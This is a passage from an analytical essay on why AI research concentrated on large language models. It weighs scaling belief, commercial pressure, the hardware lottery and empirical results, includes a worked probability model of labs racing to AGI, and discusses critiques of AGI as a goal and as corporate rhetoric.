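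Standardised text and layout may explain some of the fall. In biomedicine, the team traced much of a similar decline to standard wording about licences and authors' contributions. Computer science papers have also become more alike in layout, which could make their vocabulary more alike.

The finding also seems to conflict with the rise in diversity that Klinger and colleagues found up to 2017, but both could be right. Computer science as a whole could have become more uniform as AI took up more of it, even while AI research was expanding into new subjects. AI papers made up 20% of everything researchers uploaded to the archive in the first half of 2020.

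Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) counted keywords in 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". That number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, or about 19% of that year's papers. But the conferences also grew, and the number of papers without such a keyword nearly doubled between 2022 and 2025, from about 8,400 to about 16,100. Some of these will have used LLMs too. Even so, the count suggests that LLMs took a much larger share of a growing field without other research disappearing.

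Research on some subjects other than LLMs also grew rapidly. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), which covers 22 conferences, found that work on safety and agents grew while work on machine translation levelled off. Within language research, *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that 39 of 70 topics, with 62% of the papers, had a broadly similar share of the research in the two periods it compared.

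All these studies measure topics, and researchers can study many topics with one method. A topic model would classify a paper on translating Hindi and a paper on summarising court judgments differently, even if both adapt the same LLM. Citations give a rough idea of how far methods converged. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) reports that 46.7% of the 2021 papers in the main archive of language research cited BERT, a transformer that Google had released in 2018. Papers can cite BERT without using it, but only two other papers had ever been cited by more than 20% of the archive's papers in a single year, and one of those introduced the transformer.

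### Language research before and after ChatGPT

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) felt the change first. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 of them for an oral history. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student, recalled that people dropped many projects when BERT came out. Anna Rogers, then a junior researcher, recalled that her group decided they would "just have to work on BERT because that's what's trending".

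GPT-3 made some researchers doubt the value of their past work. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried it on the problems his recent doctoral students had worked on, and thought he could reproduce five years of a student's work in about a month. Christopher Potts of Stanford gave the model logic questions to show his group that it was a party trick, but after repeated attempts he had to admit that it was much more than that.

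According to Thomas McCoy of Yale, whole types of research stopped being interesting or practical for academics after ChatGPT's release. Some doctoral students formed support groups. Nazneen Rajani worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, where researchers had mostly chosen their own subjects. Within weeks of the release, her manager told her that the company had dismissed some of the research team and that the rest would have to work on either pretraining or the training that follows it.

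Gururaja and colleagues interviewed 26 NLP researchers between November 2022 and May 2023, and many described a cycle that began long before ChatGPT. A new method appears, and people rush to apply it to every task they can. When the easy results run out, they study its faults and look for something else, until a new method restarts the cycle. If this is right, some of the concentration around LLMs should be temporary. But several interviewees thought the current cycle had gone further than earlier ones. One said that everybody settles on a single approach and "everything else gets abandoned".

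Interviewees described how peer review and software could keep the research narrow. Reviewers have usually built their own careers on the dominant method. One interviewee said that anyone who tries to break with it will get bad reviews, though far more complained about inexperienced reviewers than about this kind of bias. Free software tools let a new student start getting results within weeks instead of six months, but only with the methods the tools support. Someone with a different idea has to write the code from scratch and then compete with people who used the tools.

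These interviews are good evidence of how the change felt but weaker evidence of how common each experience was, because both groups were mostly people who had done well enough to stay in or near the field. Not all of them agreed that a revolution had happened. Rogers told Quanta Magazine that she did not think anyone had solved language, so she was not upset, and the linguist Emily Bender called the turn to chatbots a dead end.

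### Four explanations

If belief in scaling narrowed the research, people should have committed to it before the results came in. OpenAI fits this well, since Sutskever, one of its founders, was already arguing for very big networks in 2014, years before GPT-3. Most NLP researchers do not, since few of those surveyed in 2022 had such faith in scaling, yet many were working on LLMs a year or so later. Liam Dugan, then a doctoral student, thought the people who expected scaling to produce general intelligence were a "completely crazy side" of the field until he saw ChatGPT.

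Belief may still have made it harder to question LLMs afterwards. In late 2023 Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, showed that the latest GPT models became very bad at multiplication when the numbers had three or four digits. People who did no experiments themselves asked whether she had done hers correctly, which had never happened to her before.

If commercial pressure narrowed the research, companies would concentrate on what they could sell soon and copy successful rivals, whatever their leaders thought about AGI. Meta's reorganisation in 2025 and the corporate AI groups of the expert systems boom fit this explanation better than they fit a change of belief. Klinger and colleagues' finding that companies published more than their share on recommendation systems, advertising and computing hardware, while university researchers did relatively more on medicine, law and ethics, also fits.

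This explanation does not easily account for the narrow range of research at the leading American universities. Company money may have influenced them through joint projects and shared staff, or their researchers may have responded to the same results. More money does not always reduce the variety of research, since investors have also funded companies pursuing alternatives to LLMs, including LeCun's.

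*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) offers a third explanation. In Hooker's account, an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is the long neglect of deep networks. These networks spend most of their time multiplying large grids of numbers, which involves many small calculations that can be done at once. Ordinary processors were badly suited to this because they work through instructions more or less in order and fetch data through a single narrow channel. Graphics chips, made for video games, could do thousands of these calculations in parallel. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

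Symbolic AI was luckier, because LISP and Prolog, the usual programming languages for AI until the 1990s, suited logical rules and made neural networks awkward to write. Hooker thinks the lottery continues with chips designed for today's networks. Her example is capsule networks, an alternative design meant to keep better track of how the parts of an object fit together. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the specialised chips. A new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that already have customers.

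This explanation closely fits the ImageNet contest of 2012, where the winning network combined ideas from the 1980s with two graphics cards. It fits symbolic AI badly, because that approach lost its place even though LISP machines and Japan's parallel logic computers were built for it. Suitable hardware therefore looks necessary for a method to win, but not sufficient. Hooker also admits that it is hard to know whether a losing idea would have succeeded on different machines. The transformer's success was not quite luck either, since its design made good use of existing chips, and using the available machines well is part of what makes a method good.

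The simplest explanation for the narrowing is that LLMs worked. If so, researchers should have changed direction after seeing results, including sceptics with nothing to gain. Potts and Callison-Burch did, as most computer vision researchers had after 2012. The explanation also fits the perceptron groups of the 1960s, which left neural networks when they could not train a second layer. But it cannot explain why anyone funded GPT-3 before knowing what it could do. Rival approaches also had far less computing power, so the success of LLMs does not establish that they were the best available idea.

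The evidence from NLP suggests that most researchers adopted the dominant method because of its results, while the few who produced those results worked on it because they believed in it. Money and hardware may matter more for what happens next, since they can cause lock-in, where a method stays dominant because people, tools and money are already committed to it. Klinger and colleagues compare this to the standard keyboard layout, which survives because everyone has learned it.

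While a method keeps improving, it is hard to tell whether researchers are locked into it or keep using it because it works. When the gains from larger pretraining slowed in 2024, the labs kept the transformer and put more computation into reinforcement learning. Lock-in would explain that choice, but so would good judgment, since reasoning models soon did much better. A clearer test would be whether the labs kept using transformers through a long period in which nothing they tried with them helped, but there has not been such a period.

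### Llion Jones on exploring too little

Llion Jones, one of the transformer's inventors and now chief technology officer of Sakana AI in Tokyo, thinks AI research already has too little variety. In a talk reported by VentureBeat, he said unprecedented money and talent had somehow narrowed it. In his view, investors want returns and researchers fear that someone else will publish first, so people rush their papers and avoid risky ideas. He said anyone doing standard AI research should assume that three or four other groups are doing something very similar.

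Jones compared research to reinforcement learning, in which an agent has to divide its time between exploiting what it knows and exploring what it doesn't, and can settle for a mediocre solution if it explores too little. He said the transformer came from conversations over lunch, with no pressure from management to work on any particular project. Before it appeared, researchers were making small improvements to recurrent neural networks, which read text one word at a time, and most of that work soon seemed irrelevant. Jones worries that people working on transformers are in the same position now.

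Jones concedes that "if the current technology was worse, more people would be looking for better", which weakens his argument. A field with a good method should explore less than a field with a bad one, because a new idea is less likely to beat the existing method. Jones would need to show that exploration has fallen below a sensible level, and his talk gives no way to measure that. His comparison also relies on hindsight, since researchers in 2016 could not know that a replacement for recurrent networks was near. Some of their work was useful anyway, since attention, the transformer's central mechanism, first became popular as an addition to recurrent networks.

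The duplication Jones describes supports his case better. If four groups are doing nearly the same thing, the fourth could try something else with little loss to the field. Jones does not want people to stop improving transformers, but he says the field has enough talent and money to do a lot more besides.

### An illustrative race

A made-up example shows why the fourth group might stay where it is. Ten labs are racing to build AGI by the same route, which has a 60% chance of working. If it works, each lab is equally likely to finish first, so each has a 6% chance of winning.

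One lab considers switching alone to an independent route that works with probability q. There are two ways it could win:

- Only the new route works. The probability of this is 0.4q.
- Both routes work, and a coin toss decides between this lab and the other nine. This adds 0.5 × 0.6q = 0.3q.

The lab's total chance of winning is therefore 0.7q. If q is 0.05, that is 0.035, less than 0.06, so the lab stays. Yet switching would have raised the chance that somebody succeeds from 0.60 to 0.62, because both routes would then have to fail for nobody to succeed (1 − 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.62). If q is 0.10, the lab's chance is 0.07 and it switches. The break-even point is a q of about 0.086. Below that, a lab that wants to win will not switch, even though switching would improve the field's chance of success.

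Greater confidence in the shared route makes labs less likely to leave it, whether or not that confidence is justified. If the labs think the route has a 0.9 probability of working, each expects to win with probability 0.09. A lab that switches wins with probability 0.55q, so it now needs a q of at least 0.16 to leave. Crowding makes labs more likely to leave. If the shared route's probability is 0.6 and 20 labs are on it, each wins with probability 0.03, and a q of 0.043 is enough for one to switch. With only three labs, q must be 0.29. A race between a few very large labs may therefore produce less variety than a race between many small ones.

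The example assumes that the winner takes everything and that the shared route loses nothing when one lab leaves. Real labs also earn money from LLMs while they race, which gives them another reason to stay. A start-up that cannot afford 100,000 chips has almost no chance on the shared route, so it gives up very little by trying another. That may partly explain why so many of the alternatives come from new companies. The example also leaves out costs, and an extra two percentage points might not be worth paying for a whole research programme.

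Klinger and colleagues cite an economic model in which firms race for the discoveries that pay soonest and neglect those with larger long-term benefits. They think this may justify public support for neglected methods, but warn that governments would find it hard to know which methods to support.

### The case for dropping AGI as a goal

Another proposal is to change the goal researchers are pursuing. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* argues that this goal leads people to choose badly, and that sharing the term makes them seem to agree on an aim when they don't. It also adapts Hooker's idea to describe a "goal lottery", in which a field adopts a goal because of luck or incentives rather than merit. Its example is OpenAI's definition of AGI by economic value. It also warns that the promise of a general system lets developers put off deciding what the system is for,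 and therefore how to test it.

The paper recommends pursuing many specific goals at once and giving a say to more disciplines and to the people AI affects. It also recommends dividing computing power more evenly between approaches. Its 16 authors do not expect better definitions, such as Google DeepMind's levels, to solve the problem, although they concede that some account of AGI might avoid the faults they list. They argue that people mostly want AGI as a goal because it would unite the field, which conflicts with pursuing many goals. They also think the term is now too hyped for careful definitions to repair.

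The advice to set specific goals is sensible for most research, but dropping AGI as a goal probably would not widen the field much. Language researchers did not need to believe in AGI to take up LLMs, which did their existing tasks better, and companies would still want to sell chatbots. The goal has also sometimes added variety. LeCun, Sutton and Chollet all argue for looking beyond LLMs because of what general intelligence requires. Researchers who wanted only a better translator or coding assistant would have less reason to listen to them.

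Dividing computers evenly also has a drawback, because some methods work only at a large scale. If every approach received a hundredth of the world's AI chips, perhaps none would get a fair test. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI compared large models to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that physicists need for certain experiments. But physicists share their collider, while the companies that own the largest models decide who may examine them. Public computing for a few large experiments on neglected methods might serve the paper's purpose better than equal shares.

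### AGI as corporate rhetoric

Some scholars study what company leaders achieve by talking about AGI. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, and reads them as attempts to create a "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared public picture of a desirable future that technology will bring about.

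Barkett finds the same four moves in both essays. Each writer denies being a prophet and then prophesies. Each presents AGI as the next stage of history, admits to risks within a generally hopeful story, and implies that companies like his are indispensable without dwelling on what they sell. Barkett argues that such writing closes off other futures by leaving them out. The essays don't raise the possibility that AGI might develop more slowly or under someone else's control, so readers aren't prompted to compare it with the future the essays describe.

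Barkett accepts that chief executives write this way partly to reassure investors and regulators, but he thinks the essays also help to create the authority they seem to express, because they establish their writers as the people entitled to say what AGI will mean. He finds it significant that two rivals with good reasons to sound different made the same moves, and he attributes this at least partly to their companies' shared position.

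Amodei worked at OpenAI for more than four years, so the two men may write alike simply because they learned to think about AGI in the same place. They may also both believe what they wrote. Barkett acknowledges that imitation and shared market pressures could have contributed. Two essays are also a small sample, and his method does not cover how readers responded.

These essays also appeared too late to have caused all of the narrowing. Computer science papers had been growing more alike since at least 2015, and the number of language-model papers at the main conferences had jumped the year before the essays appeared. Earlier promises, such as those OpenAI made to Microsoft in 2019, might have had more influence. Finding out would require tracing particular decisions, for example by checking whether grant applications and job advertisements adopted the companies' language before or after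 the models began to work.
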